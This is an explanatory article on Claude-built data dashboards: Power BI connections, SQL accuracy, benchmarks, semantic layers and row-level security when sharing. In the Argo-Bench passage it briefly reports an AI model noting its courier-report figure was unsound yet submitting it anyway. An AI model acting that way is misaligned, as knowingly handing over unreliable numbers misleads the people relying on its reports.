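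A semantic model offers some protection. It is a layer between the raw tables and the reports where a data team defines and maintains the measures, the relationships between tables and the names people use. When a column changes, the team can correct the definition once, and queries that use the measure keep working. Power BI, Microsoft's BI software, is built around these models, and users soon tried connecting Claude to them.

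### The Power BI test

Any suitable MCP server can supply data to a dashboard. Power BI is a useful test of this design because Anthropic had no ready-made connector for Power BI's semantic models. Bakhshi had to rely on the general design and succeeded with the beta in October.

The MCP server has to be remote, meaning that it runs at an internet address Anthropic's systems can reach. A local server, which runs on the user's own computer, can supply data while Claude Code is building a page, but the published page can't call it. Anthropic explains that claude.ai makes the calls on the page's behalf, and claude.ai can't reach a server on the user's computer. A dashboard built from a local server would therefore show only the data collected while it was being built.

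Not all remote servers work with live dashboards, though. In October, Tabular Editor found that Microsoft's Power BI server for querying models worked, but its Fabric IQ server didn't. Fabric is Microsoft's wider data platform, which includes Power BI. The Power BI server was still in preview, Microsoft's term for an unfinished release. Anthropic also offers tunnels that connect Claude to servers inside a company's private network without exposing those servers to the internet, but the company's technical staff have to install the tunnels.

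Setting up the connection takes several steps in Microsoft's systems before the user does anything in Claude:

1. A Fabric administrator turns on the Power BI MCP server, which is off by default. The administrator can allow it for everyone or only for certain groups, and the change can take up to 15 minutes, according to MintMCP, a company that sells software for managing MCP connections.
2. The administrator also enables the setting that lets outside programs run queries on semantic models, which Bakhshi lists separately.
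3. Someone with the right permissions registers an application in Microsoft Entra, the service that handles sign-ins. Some services let an AI assistant register itself automatically, but Entra does not. The registration includes the permissions the application needs and a redirect URI, the address to which Microsoft returns people after they sign in.
4. A user adds the server's address to Claude as a custom connector. DataSelf, whose guide covers Claude specifically, also has users find the ID of the semantic model, which is part of its web address in Fabric.
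5. Each user signs in with a Microsoft account. They need what Power BI calls Build permission on the model, which not everyone who can read a report has.

The registration produces two codes, one for the application and one for the company's Microsoft account, according to Dust's *Power BI*, a guide for a different AI assistant. Microsoft uses them to identify the program requesting access and the organisation it belongs to. The user's own sign-in then determines what data they can get, which matters for row-level security.

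After that, the process is much the same as for a warehouse, except that Claude writes in DAX, Power BI's query language. The server gives Claude the model's schema and runs the queries. If the signup data were in Power BI, Claude could use a query like this:

```dax
EVALUATE
SUMMARIZECOLUMNS(
    'Date'[Month],
    "Signups per day", [Signups per day]
)
```

"EVALUATE" returns a table, and "SUMMARIZECOLUMNS" groups it by month. "[Signups per day]" is a measure for which the data team has already decided which accounts count and how to divide by days. Claude only has to choose the right measure, whereas in the SQL example it had to make those decisions itself.

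Bakhshi's dashboard used the measures, relationships and business rules already in the Power BI model. Claude didn't create a new model, and Bakhshi didn't have to export the full dataset. But the query results do leave Power BI through the MCP connection so that Claude can process and display them. A company that allows the connection lets those results reach Anthropic's systems, even if the underlying tables stay where they are.

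A Power BI specialist's successful test shows that a dashboard can draw on a source outside Anthropic's list and that the method isn't limited to SQL, though one test doesn't show that the connection is reliable. The result also gives companies with good semantic models a reason to connect Claude to those models instead of the raw tables beneath them.

### How much technical skill does it take?

Users can ask for a dashboard without programming. Bakhshi described the Power BI dashboard in plain English and wrote no DAX, and the manager in the signup example doesn't need to write SQL.

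However clearly an employee describes the dashboard, the data still has to be connected, and the steps depend on the source. A salesperson with a Salesforce account may only have to sign in, if their company allows the connector. For Power BI, administrators of both Fabric and Entra have to act first, and they may be on different teams at a large company. A Snowflake connection may require someone to create a restricted role.

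The data team therefore still has work to do, but it does much of that work once per source instead of once per question. After an administrator connects the Power BI model, a colleague with Build permission can ask about signups, then regions, then last year, without filing a ticket.

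## How far can the numbers on a dashboard be trusted?

A number on a Claude dashboard is most trustworthy when the data team has defined the metric and someone has compared the result with a figure the company already relies on. Without those steps, Claude can write a query that runs and produces a tidy chart of wrong numbers. The best systems now score above 90% on one well-known test of database questions, but the best model solves only about a third of the tasks in a newer test that is closer to company work.

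### Visible errors and silent errors

A query for a missing column fails with an error message, so Claude or the user knows that something needs fixing. A silent error is more dangerous because the query runs and returns a believable but wrong result.

Suppose a shop has three orders worth 100 each, and it shipped the third in two parcels. Its database has one table for orders and another for parcels:

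| order_id | amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 |

| parcel_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 3 |

A manager asks for the total value of shipped orders. Claude needs the parcels table to see which orders have gone out, so it might join the two tables, which means matching rows that have the same order number:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS shipped_value
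FROM orders o
JOIN parcels p ON p.order_id = o.order_id;
```

Suppose a shop ships three orders worth 100 each, and order 3 goes out in two parcels. Joining the orders to the parcels creates one row per parcel, so order 3 is counted twice and the total is 400 instead of 300. Each refresh repeats the mistake and updates the refresh time.

One tempting repair makes things worse. Changing the first line to "SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)" tells the database to add each different amount only once. All three orders are worth 100, so the answer becomes 100. A correct query uses the parcels table only to check which orders have shipped:

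```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS shipped_value
FROM orders
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM parcels);
```

In a real shop, the error would be harder to notice. If 5% of orders ship in two parcels and those orders are of average value, the dashboard overstates sales by 5%. The trend still looks right as long as that share stays the same. If the shop starts splitting more orders, the dashboard shows sales growth that didn't happen.

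People make this mistake too. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the reference answers that human annotators had written for a widely used test. In four of them, a join or similar operation had duplicated rows, and the annotators had not removed the duplicates.

Other silent errors are much larger. Rumiantsau and Fokeev found in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) that AI models querying a retail database often added up its daily stock counts across every date, so a box that sat on a shelf for three years was counted about a thousand times. Someone who knows the business would spot that total at once, but the query is valid, so the database returns it without an error.

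### Two meanings of "active customer"

A query can also be correct SQL but measure something other than what the user had in mind. Suppose a company had revenue of 210,000 last quarter. Its finance team counts customers as active if they ordered in the past 90 days, which gives 4,200 people. Its app team counts everyone who logged in during the past 30 days, which gives 6,000. Revenue per active customer is 50 by finance's definition and 35 by the app team's.

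If a manager asks for "revenue per active customer" and Claude picks a definition without mentioning it, the chart has the same title whichever definition Claude picked. Two managers who ask in separate chats could bring different figures to the same meeting, each correct under its own definition.

*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) uses almost the same example. Anthropic's data team asks which actions make a user active, whether fraudulent accounts count, and how far back to look. The team attributes most of the wrong answers it sees to this kind of ambiguity, to outdated definitions, and to Claude not finding the right information among a huge number of fields. It considers writing the SQL trivial by comparison.

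### What the standard tests measure

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a correct database query. Researchers usually score it by execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a reference query.

This method accepts any query that returns the right result, however it is written, so a wrong query can pass by chance. If the shop had sent every order in a single parcel, the faulty join would have returned 300 and passed. When Jin and Zhu reviewed 100 test questions, they had to change the data in six cases to stop wrong queries from passing this way.

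Two tests are especially common. BIRD (*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*) has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries on 95 databases, many with untidy real-world values. Questions can come with a hint about what a term means in the data. The databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* come from real applications and often have more than 1,000 columns. A correct answer can take over 100 lines of SQL. The Snow version of Spider 2.0 has 547 questions on databases hosted by Snowflake.

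Researchers added harder variants in 2026. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* covers queries that call AI functions inside the database. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* introduced the Data Agent Benchmark, whose 104 questions cover 17 datasets and require a model to combine information from several databases.

| Test | Best score | Date | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 82.4% | September 2026 | Top leaderboard entry |
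| Spider 2.0-Snow | 96.7% | September 2026 | Top leaderboard entry |
| Spider 2.0-AIFunc | 70.3% | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Data Agent Benchmark | 57% | March 2026 | Best agent tested, on its first attempt |

Progress has been fast. The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow was 23.8% when the test came out, and GPT-4 scored about 55% on BIRD in 2023. The leading system on BIRD still scores below the human score of 93%, which was set by data engineers and database students.

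A company can't judge from the top scores how well Claude will do, though, because leaderboard entries are often systems built for this kind of task. In June, Google reported 80% on BIRD for its own Gemini-SQL2 and about 71% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The gap is wider on Spider 2.0-Snow, where *ProSPy* (2026) reported 60.5% with Claude Opus 4.5 in a system that answers each question once, without a vote among several attempts. Newer Claude models may do better.

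XLANG Lab has also published the expected results for every Spider 2.0 question so that teams can score themselves. This lets a team adjust its system until it matches those answers, but a company's own questions don't come with an answer file.

### Wrong answers in the answer keys

A score is only as reliable as the reference answers used to calculate it. Jin and Zhu had an AI reviewer look for problems in the answers, and human SQL experts then decided each case. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

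Some mistakes were simple. One BIRD question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used a column that also included kindergarten. In other cases, the question had several reasonable readings and the answer key accepted only one. Seven Spider questions required the system to strip out quotation marks, although their wording didn't include that instruction.

The researchers then reviewed a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors and tested 16 systems on both versions. Twelve scored higher on the corrected version. A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while another system fell from second to eleventh. BIRD scores may therefore understate how good many systems are, and a buyer can't rely on the ranking to choose between them.

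If many of Spider's reference answers are wrong, a system that is always right can't score 96.7%, because it would disagree with the answer key too often. XLANG Lab may have fixed many of the errors when it updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the version used in the audit. If it didn't, the leading systems have partly learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

### A test closer to dashboard work

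A simulation avoids the problem of faulty answer keys, because its designers know what happened. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders in a year. Its records fill a data warehouse of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The researchers gave 14 AI models 210 tasks, including forecasting, finding fraud and publishing the data for dashboards. They work for TextQL, which sells its own data agents and so has an interest in showing that the job is hard.

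Claude Opus 5.5 came first. It solved 34.8% of the tasks (scoring at least 95 points out of 100) and averaged 59.5 points. On the dashboard tasks it averaged 84.6, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.0. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, averaged zero on the dashboard tasks. TextQL did not test Anthropic's Fable models.

Those results came from the highest effort setting TextQL tested, at which Opus averaged 82 steps and $4.71 per task. At low effort, its overall average score was about 27 points lower. A dashboard that Claude builds quickly may therefore be less reliable than the headline score suggests.

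Across all 14 models, about two thirds of the dashboard tables that had the required structure, including the right columns, got no points for their values because the numbers were wrong.

One task required a table showing whether discount offers had paid off for members and non-members. When a member's card was declined, the company continued their benefits for seven days and then stopped them, but its records still showed the contract as active for weeks. Twenty-four of the failed attempts used the contract dates to decide who was a member. Seven of those had every other figure right to within a few dollars. Only three attempts produced the correct table, and all three determined membership from the billing history instead.

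Another task was to count how often couriers' phones had reported their location. The phones reported every half hour while a courier was idle, but the data warehouse kept only the hourly reports. Of 47 completed attempts, 46 got every monthly count wrong. GPT-6 Astra detected the problem and wrote that its figure didn't establish the number of reports, but submitted the figure anyway.

The simulated warehouse is tidier than most real ones. It has no abandoned tables or contradictory figures, which the project's consultants called the biggest difference from their clients' systems. But the models had no semantic model to guide them, which a well-run company might provide. Each model attempted each task only once per setting. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore present the scores as a comparison of models, not as an estimate of how they would perform at a real company.

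### Why eight charts are riskier than one

Small error rates add up on a page with many charts. Suppose each chart has a 95% chance of being right, and an error in one has no effect on the others. The chance that all eight charts on a dashboard are right is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

so about one dashboard in three has at least one wrong chart. The result depends heavily on the accuracy of each chart:

| Chance that one chart is right | Chance that all eight are right |
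|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |

For a 95% chance that the whole page is right, each chart has to be right 99.4% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, because charts on the same page often share tables and definitions. If Claude uses the wrong meaning of "active customer", every chart about active customers is wrong. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test with three company analysis tasks, found that 42.2% of the points agents lost involved mistakes that spread from one answer to another, counting both the original mistakes and the errors carried forward.

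If the charts share errors, the chance that the whole page is correct rises above 66%, to as much as 95% if they always succeed or fail together. But a bad page then has several wrong charts that agree with one another. A manager who checks customer numbers against revenue per customer would see nothing odd, because both charts use the same wrong count.

### Can a user catch the error?

The query Anthropic shows behind each number is useful to someone who can read SQL and knows the tables. The shop's faulty query doesn't show that an order can have two parcels. The shop's own analyst would probably suspect it, but a skilled programmer from another company might not.

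Jin and Zhu found errors in the answer keys of both tests, and the most common problem was the annotators' limited understanding of the data or its structure. It affected about 58% of the faulty examples in each test, even though the annotators knew SQL and had written the queries themselves.

Managers who can't read SQL can ask Claude what the query does, but this isn't an independent check, because the model that wrote the query may repeat the same mistake when explaining it. Claude might describe the faulty query as calculating "the total value of all orders with at least one parcel". That is what the query should calculate, so the manager would be reassured even though the number is wrong.

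Asking an AI model to look for mistakes works better than asking it for an explanation. At Anthropic, adding a separate review step that challenges every assumption behind an answer raised accuracy by 6% on the company's test questions. Adding the step also used 32% more tokens, the units of text that determine the cost, and took 72% longer. When the team used a cheaper model for the review, most of the benefit disappeared.

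Such reviews still miss a lot. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2025 test with 2,018 examples in which the best models could tell whether a query misinterpreted the question or the data only about 75% of the time. *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026) describes a review pass on ChatGPT's work that corrected a row count but approved two wrong conclusions.

A good check uses information that the original query didn't. In the discount task from Argo-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol compared its list of members with the orders on which customers had received a member benefit. It found 1,057 orders that should have had a benefit and didn't, so it started again and got the right answer. A manager can do something similar without SQL:

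- Compare one total with a figure that finance has already approved for the same period.
- Ask Claude how many orders there are and how many rows it added up. In the shop, the answers would be three and four.
- Ask which definition Claude used for each important term, and whether the data supports another one.

A dashboard also gives readers more context than a single number in a chat. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes how Anthropic's employees may get one or two figures in a Slack message, without the trend lines that would help them judge whether the figures make sense. People who don't look at that data regularly are likely to accept a confidently worded wrong answer. A chart of the past year would help them notice a sudden jump, but not a number that has been 5% too high all along.

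Anthropic's data team says it doesn't have a robust solution to silent errors yet. The team requires a person to approve anything meant for the company's leaders, and it compares the most important metrics with an approved dashboard every day.

### Do semantic models make Claude more accurate?

A semantic model, or semantic layer, can prevent definition errors by recording what "active customer" or "revenue" means before anyone queries the data. The clearest controlled evidence comes from Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, which sells such software.

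The researchers gave three AI models the same questions about a retail database with 25 tables. In one round, the models got only the definitions of the tables and columns. In the other, they also got a document of about 9,000 characters that explained the measures, how to interpret ambiguous words, and the quirks of the data. Each model had one attempt at each question and couldn't look at the data first. They left out one of the 100 questions because its reference query used too much memory.

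| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

All three models improved by 17 to 23 percentage points. The differences between them were not statistically significant in either round, so on these questions the document mattered far more than the choice of model.

Cube's design probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be for everyday questions, because it includes questions chosen to depend on quirks of the database. For example, the data ends in 2009, so a model that looks for "last quarter" in the current year finds nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own, though any bias would have affected both rounds. The low scores also don't apply directly to Claude Data, because Claude can explore a connected source and correct its queries.

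Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong even with the document. One reason may be that a model can ignore written advice. *GROUND* (2026) distinguishes definitions that a model only reads from definitions that software enforces. With enforced definitions, the model chooses an approved measure and the software writes the SQL. Power BI's measures work much like this, so Claude had fewer decisions to make in Bakhshi's test.

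A 2026 comparison by dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, tested the enforced kind. Rumiantsau and Fokeev report that accuracy rose from 90.0% with ordinary SQL to 98.2% with the semantic layer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 84.1% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. When the models failed with SQL, they usually gave a confident wrong number, but with the semantic layer they usually responded that they couldn't answer, which is better for a dashboard because it leaves a chart empty rather than wrong.

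Older research by people who don't sell such software supports this. In the original BIRD study, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 35% to 55% when each question came with a short hint about the data. Human experts improved from 72% to 93%, so even people who are good at SQL get many questions wrong when nobody has told them what the data means.

Anthropic reports a far bigger effect from its own system. Without "skills", which are written instructions on where to find data and how to use it, Claude answered no more than 21% of the company's test questions correctly. With them, accuracy was consistently above 95%. The skills direct Claude to an enforced semantic layer first, then to about 30 reference files if that layer doesn't cover the question. Anthropic chose the questions, built the system and sells Claude, so the result suggests what a well-prepared company might achieve but doesn't predict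 a new customer's accuracy. The system runs in Claude Code rather than Claude Data.

The same team found that accuracy fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month as the company's data changed and the instructions didn't. The team now updates the instructions in the same step as the data. It also tried having an AI model write the metric definitions from raw tables and old queries. The definitions looked plausible but made accuracy worse. Anthropic recommends that Claude draft the documentation and a person take responsibility for each definition.

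The definitions in a semantic model can't prevent every error. On the Data Agent Benchmark, 90% of failures came from a wrong plan or a mistake in carrying it out, not from choosing the wrong data. But every question in that test has a single correct answer, so there was less ambiguity for a semantic model to remove.

### What a certified badge means

Certified queries, which are still in beta, let a company keep its agreed definitions in Claude Data. According to Anthropic, the company's data team certifies the queries that everyone should use, and charts built on them get a "certified" badge. If the team certifies a query that counts active customers by orders in the past 90 days, both managers in the earlier example can use it and get 4,200.

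The badge tells a reader that the data team has approved the metric's definition. That is valuable for someone who can't judge the SQL, because a person who knows the tables has done so. It also makes conflicting dashboards less likely. But several things can still go wrong:

- **The data may be incomplete.** If last night's orders never reached the warehouse, a certified query returns a number that is too low.
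- **The definition may be old.** A query that was correct in November can be wrong in January if the company changes how it records orders.
- **The metric may not fit the question.** A certified count of active customers includes people who have only ever returned what they bought, which a manager asking about loyal customers may not expect.
- **The data team may have made a mistake.** The annotators who wrote the BIRD and Spider answers were also supposed to be the authority on what was correct.

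A page can also mix certified and uncertified charts. If a certified revenue figure is next to a customer count that Claude worked out itself, readers may trust both equally. If they divide one by the other to get revenue per customer, the result is only as reliable as the uncertified count.

A certified query gives an approved answer to one question, so it covers less than a semantic model, which defines parts that people can combine into many answers. If the query counts active customers and a manager asks for the count by country, a person or a tool has to change the query. Before a company relies on the badge, its data team should test whether a chart keeps it after a user adds a filter or splits the result into groups. The team should also decide who reviews each certified query and how often.

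### Tests of Claude's own dashboards

No independent tester appears to have published an accuracy test of Claude Data by early December 2026. The most careful hands-on test of a Claude dashboard is tl;dv's, which used the nine recorded sales calls. tl;dv has a reason to recommend Claude, because it sells a meeting recorder that can supply Claude with data, and a reason to find fault with it, because it also sells competing AI dashboards.

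tl;dv invented a company with three customers, a new prospect and a competitor. An employee wrote down the facts that each call had to contain, then staged the calls with a colleague in October and November. Claude built a dashboard from the recordings, and the tester scored it from 0 to 3 on each of five developments, such as a renewal at risk and a broken promise.

Claude got 14 of the 15 points. It lost one because it reported that a customer's overtime costs were falling but couldn't find the figures, which it admitted. It counted a call with two recordings only once, and when asked about the new prospect's budget, it correctly said the prospect hadn't given one. It also found a mistake in the test itself: a customer complained about a date that, according to the October calls, the company had never promised her.

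The most important error happened outside the scored part. An AI summary of one meeting had described a competitor's offer as the customer's "target" price. When the tester asked about that account, Claude repeated the claim instead of checking the transcript. Like the shop's 400, this was a silent error in which Claude could access the right information but used a convenient source that was wrong.

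Five scored items from nine calls are too few to estimate an error rate, and the test involved no SQL or warehouse. The test shows that Claude can organise a small amount of material well and be open about gaps, but it provides little evidence about whether Claude would join two tables correctly.

Another early user, Bakhshi, mainly tested whether the Power BI connection and filters worked. In its first impressions, Tabular Editor argued that companies with good semantic models can adopt new tools like this one faster. Tabular Editor sells software for building those models, but the controlled tests support its view.

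A company therefore has to test for itself how accurate Claude Data is with its data. Anthropic suggests collecting questions with known answers, up to a few dozen for each business area, and fixing the date of the data so that the correct answers don't change. At first, Anthropic's own data team didn't let an area's staff use the system until the system answered about 90% of that area's questions correctly.

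Collecting reference answers can be the hard part of testing an analytics agent. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes a test at a large online marketplace. Finance was the only area with complete reference answers, and it had ten questions, so one wrong answer changes the score by ten percentage points.

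## Who sees which data when a dashboard is shared?

People who open a shared Claude dashboard normally get data through their own connection to the source, so two colleagues can see different numbers on the same dashboard. Live sharing, a beta feature of Claude Data, instead shows colleagues the results from the author's connection. Some dashboards also contain saved data, which anyone who can open the dashboard may be able to read, regardless of their access to the source.

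### One dashboard, three regional managers

Suppose a company has three sales regions. Dana, the sales director, may see all of them, and each manager may see only one.

| Region | Manager | Sales in November |
|---|---|---|
| North | Amira | 500,000 |
| South | Ben | 300,000 |
| West | Chloe | 200,000 |

The data team enforces this with row-level security, a database rule that limits each user to the rows they may see. When Ben asks for total sales, the database adds up the southern rows and returns 300,000. Dana gets 1,000,000 from the same query.

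Now someone builds a dashboard with total sales and a bar for each region, and shares it. What a colleague sees depends on which account runs the query, or on whether a query runs at all:

| Source of the numbers | Dana builds it, Ben opens it | Ben builds it, Amira opens it |
|---|---|---|
| A query under the viewer's account | South | North |
| A query under the author's account | All three regions | South |
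| A query under a service account that can read everything | All three regions | All three regions |
| Results saved when the author built the page | All three regions, as of the last save | South, as of the last save |

Using the viewer's account follows the company's rule in both cases. But Ben sees 300,000 under "Total sales" while Amira sees 500,000, and either of them could paste their figure into a presentation as the company's total. Dana can ask Claude to list the included regions next to the number.

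If the dashboard loads data through its author's account, everyone sees the same figure, but Ben also sees two regions he shouldn't. If Ben is the author, Amira sees his region instead of her own.

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. If a dashboard uses one, the data it shows depends only on what the company lets that account read, which could be as little as monthly totals, and not on who built the dashboard. Anthropic uses this design in Claude Tag and, in the set-up guides, tells administrators to create a dedicated account for services such as HubSpot, Linear and Notion.

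Saved results don't reflect later changes in permissions. If Ben leaves the sales department, the database stops showing him southern sales, but a copy that someone saved in November still contains them.

Other dashboard software offers a choice between these designs. In Databricks, a data platform that Claude can also query, published dashboards use the publisher's permissions by default. Databricks' *Share a dashboard* warns that this might expose data to people without direct access to it. The author can choose each viewer's own permissions instead. According to Databricks, drafts always use the viewer's permissions, so Ben could see only South in a draft, then all three regions after Dana publishes it with the default setting.

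### What Claude does by default

Anthropic made the opposite choice. According to *Share artifacts*, an artifact that draws on connected apps uses the viewer's connections, and viewers who can't access a source see an error in that part of the page. If Ben has connected the sales database to Claude under his own login, he sees South's sales figures; otherwise, he sees no sales figures.

Each viewer, like the author, must approve the connectors first. Viewers who decline can still read the rest of the page. According to Anthropic, the page never receives anyone's login details.

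If a dashboard has a button that posts a message or updates a record, that action also runs under the account of the person who clicks it. A sales chart doesn't need a tool that can do either, so Ben should be suspicious if the permission request includes one. If he turns that tool off, it stays off on later visits.

This default has two weak points. The first is that row-level security works only if each manager signs in to the connector under their own name. If the company gives all three the same database login, the database can't distinguish them and returns the same rows to each.

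The other is text that Claude wrote into the page earlier. The viewer's permissions apply to data that the page fetches when it opens, but not to words and numbers already written there. If Claude wrote the headline "North leads with 500,000" while Dana was building the dashboard, Ben can read it above a chart that shows only South. Dana should ask Claude to have the page generate such sentences from the viewer's own data, or leave them out.

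The same problem applies to public links. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Share artifacts* ruled out "Anyone with the link" for artifacts that connect to apps. The current version allows it. Most of these pages open without a Claude account, but the connected parts don't work for outsiders. A stranger with the link to Dana's dashboard would see no live sales data, but would still see the layout, the titles and the headline about North.

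### Saved data travels with the page

The dashboard that tl;dv built from nine sales calls kept its data in attached files. tl;dv reports that Claude warned the tester, "Anyone you share it with can read those files." Anyone who received the dashboard could therefore read everything the customers had said in those calls, including parts that no chart used.

A filter doesn't solve this. If Dana's dashboard saves the rows for all three regions and hides North and West when Ben opens it, the North and West rows are still in the file.

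US government agencies recently made this mistake with public Power BI dashboards. FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (2026) describes how Abigail Haddad, an independent data scientist, looked for the raw data behind a federal hiring dashboard. With Claude's help, she found an access point that returned the underlying records on request. She then found nearly 50 government dashboards that exposed their data in the same way and had column names that looked sensitive.

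At least three agencies confirmed accidentally publishing personal information. Their dashboards covered domestic violence assessments in Utah, juvenile justice in El Paso County, Texas, and a federal health programme for people affected by the 11 September 2001 attacks. The visible charts did not show this information. FedScoop found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Microsoft maintains that access to the underlying data is a feature of Power BI, and that the data's owner is responsible for keeping personal information out.

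The agencies were wrong to assume that data is safe if no chart shows it, and the same assumption is wrong for a Claude dashboard with saved files. Nobody has reported a similar exposure through Claude Data, however, and a Claude artifact starts out private, whereas the agencies had deliberately made their dashboards public.

Claude artifacts can also store information, such as the items in a team's task tracker, in a space shared by everyone who opens them. If the page has a public link, people outside the organisation can read that information once they sign in to Claude. Anthropic's sharing guide doesn't specify whether Claude Data keeps its saved copies in this shared space. The simplest precaution is to ask Claude, before sharing, whether the dashboard has saved any data and where.

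When someone on a Team or Enterprise plan shares an artifact made in a chat before 16 September 2026, viewers also get access to the attachments and files in that chat. If Dana uploaded a national spreadsheet in August to make Ben a chart of the South, sharing the chart also gives him access to the whole spreadsheet.

### Bakhshi's test of row-level security

Bakhshi's October test with Power BI also dealt with row-level security. In Power BI, a data team creates a role with a filter and then adds people to the role. The filter for Ben's role could be this line of DAX:

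```dax
'Sales'[Region] = "South"
```

Who the filter restricts depends on each person's level of access to the workspace, where Power BI keeps reports and semantic models. Microsoft's *Row-level security (RLS) with Power BI* explains that the filters restrict only people with Viewer permissions, not Admins, Members or Contributors. If Ben once helped build a report and is still a Contributor, he sees all three regions even after the data team adds him to the South role.

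That explains the permission changes in the test. Bakhshi did three things:

1. Removed the permissions at the level of the workspace, since a high level of access there cancels the filter.
2. Granted permissions directly on the semantic model, since a user without a workspace role otherwise can't query it.
3. Assigned the row-level security role, which determines the rows.

Refreshing the dashboard after the permissions changed was not enough. Bakhshi emphasises the authenticated identity, which is the Microsoft account the connector signed in with. A refresh repeats the queries through the existing connection without asking anyone to sign in again, so the results stay the same if that connection belongs to a different account from the one whose permissions changed. Saved results could have a similar effect, because a page that displays an extract or figures from the browser's memory can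 show rows from before the change. Someone who runs into this should disconnect the connector, sign in with the right account and ask Claude to fetch the data again.

Bakhshi calls the combination of row-level security, connector identity and sharing "the big gotcha". Under Anthropic's rules at the time, a colleague who opened the dashboard should have used their own Power BI connection, so someone in the South role would see South data, someone in the North role would see North data, and someone without a connection would see an error. Bakhshi did not find these results; they are what the documentation implies, and an organisation that depends on row-level security should test them with its own accounts.

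In the check, two test users with different roles open the same dashboard, and the data team compares their totals with the ones that Power BI's "Test as role" feature gives for each role. The test should include a user who has just changed roles, because a simple refresh failed in that case.

### What live sharing changes

Live sharing, which Anthropic added with Claude Data, is the one exception to the rule about viewers' connections. Under that rule, a dashboard is useless to colleagues without a warehouse login, and at many companies most people don't have one. With live sharing, Dana can show monthly revenue to 200 people without asking the data team for 200 logins, and they all see the same number.

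Live sharing also changes the answer to the question behind Bakhshi's test. When Ben opens a dashboard with live sharing, Power BI receives the query from the author's account, so the role the data team gave Ben has no effect. If Dana is the author, Ben sees all three regions. Putting Dana in a restricted role wouldn't help if she is an Admin of the workspace, because Power BI doesn't apply the filters to Admins. Bakhshi's test predates live sharing, so it can't show how the two features work together in practice.

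Live sharing therefore suits data that everyone on the list is allowed to see in full. For regional sales, Dana can either leave live sharing off and have each manager connect to the source, or make one dashboard per region, with queries that return only that region's data. Separate dashboards are manageable for three managers, but a chain with 80 shops would do better to have each manager connect to the source.

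Three questions are worth putting to Anthropic before a company relies on the feature, because the sharing guide doesn't answer them:

- Can a viewer's choice in a filter start a new query under the author's account, or do viewers only get results that the author has already loaded?
- What happens when the author leaves? Artifacts shared with an organisation stay shared, but a company normally closes a former employee's database login, and the queries should then fail.
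- Does the dashboard tell viewers whose access they are using? Ben might otherwise assume that he is allowed to pass on whatever he sees.

### Which controls does a company have?

Anthropic provides the controls over pages and connectors. The customer has to restrict the data itself, in the source.

| Control | Who is responsible | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| External sharing | Anthropic provides it, and an owner of the organisation's account sets it | Whether anyone outside can open a page through a link |
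| Email invitations | Anthropic provides it, and an owner sets it | Whether named outsiders can open a page |
| Artifact connectors | Anthropic provides it, and an owner sets it | Whether pages can fetch data through connectors |
| Connector permissions by role | Anthropic provides it on Enterprise plans, and an administrator sets it | Which connectors, and which tools in them, each group can use |
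| Customer-managed encryption keys | Anthropic supports them, and the customer manages the keys | Whether stored data stays readable |
| Read-only database account | The customer | Which tables Claude can read |
| Row-level security | The customer | Which rows each account gets |

On Team and Enterprise plans, artifacts stay inside the organisation unless an owner allows external sharing, either in general or for a single artifact. Turning external sharing off blocks existing links but doesn't delete them. If an owner turns it back on, even a year later, the old links work again.

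Email invitations are on by default on Team plans and off on Enterprise plans. They are safer than links because each works for only one person, but an artifact can accumulate up to 50 outside guests. Guests who have accepted keep their access until someone removes them, even if the employee who invited them leaves. Guests with editing rights can now invite others, which the earlier rules didn't allow, and the artifact's owner gets a notification when they do. For a sales dashboard, "Can view" is enough for almost everyone.

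Since 28 May, Anthropic has let administrators on Enterprise plans control access more precisely by choosing which connectors, and which individual tools on them, each custom role can use. For example, the sales team could have the tool that runs queries but not the one that deletes data sources. Administrators can also review audit logs, as EconoTimes reported. The logs record when someone publishes, shares or deletes an artifact, which helps administrators trace who shared a page with whom.

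Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) let a company control the key that encrypts its stored data and make the data unreadable by withdrawing the key. Anthropic announced CMEK support in artifacts on 8 October. The keys protect stored copies but don't affect which colleagues can open a dashboard. Companies with their own keys still use the older live artifacts, so they should ask whether Claude Data fully supports their set-up.

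The customer's most useful control is the restricted, read-only database role that Cornelißen recommends. In many databases, the core of it looks like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE claude_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA reporting TO claude_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON reporting.sales_by_region TO claude_reader;
```

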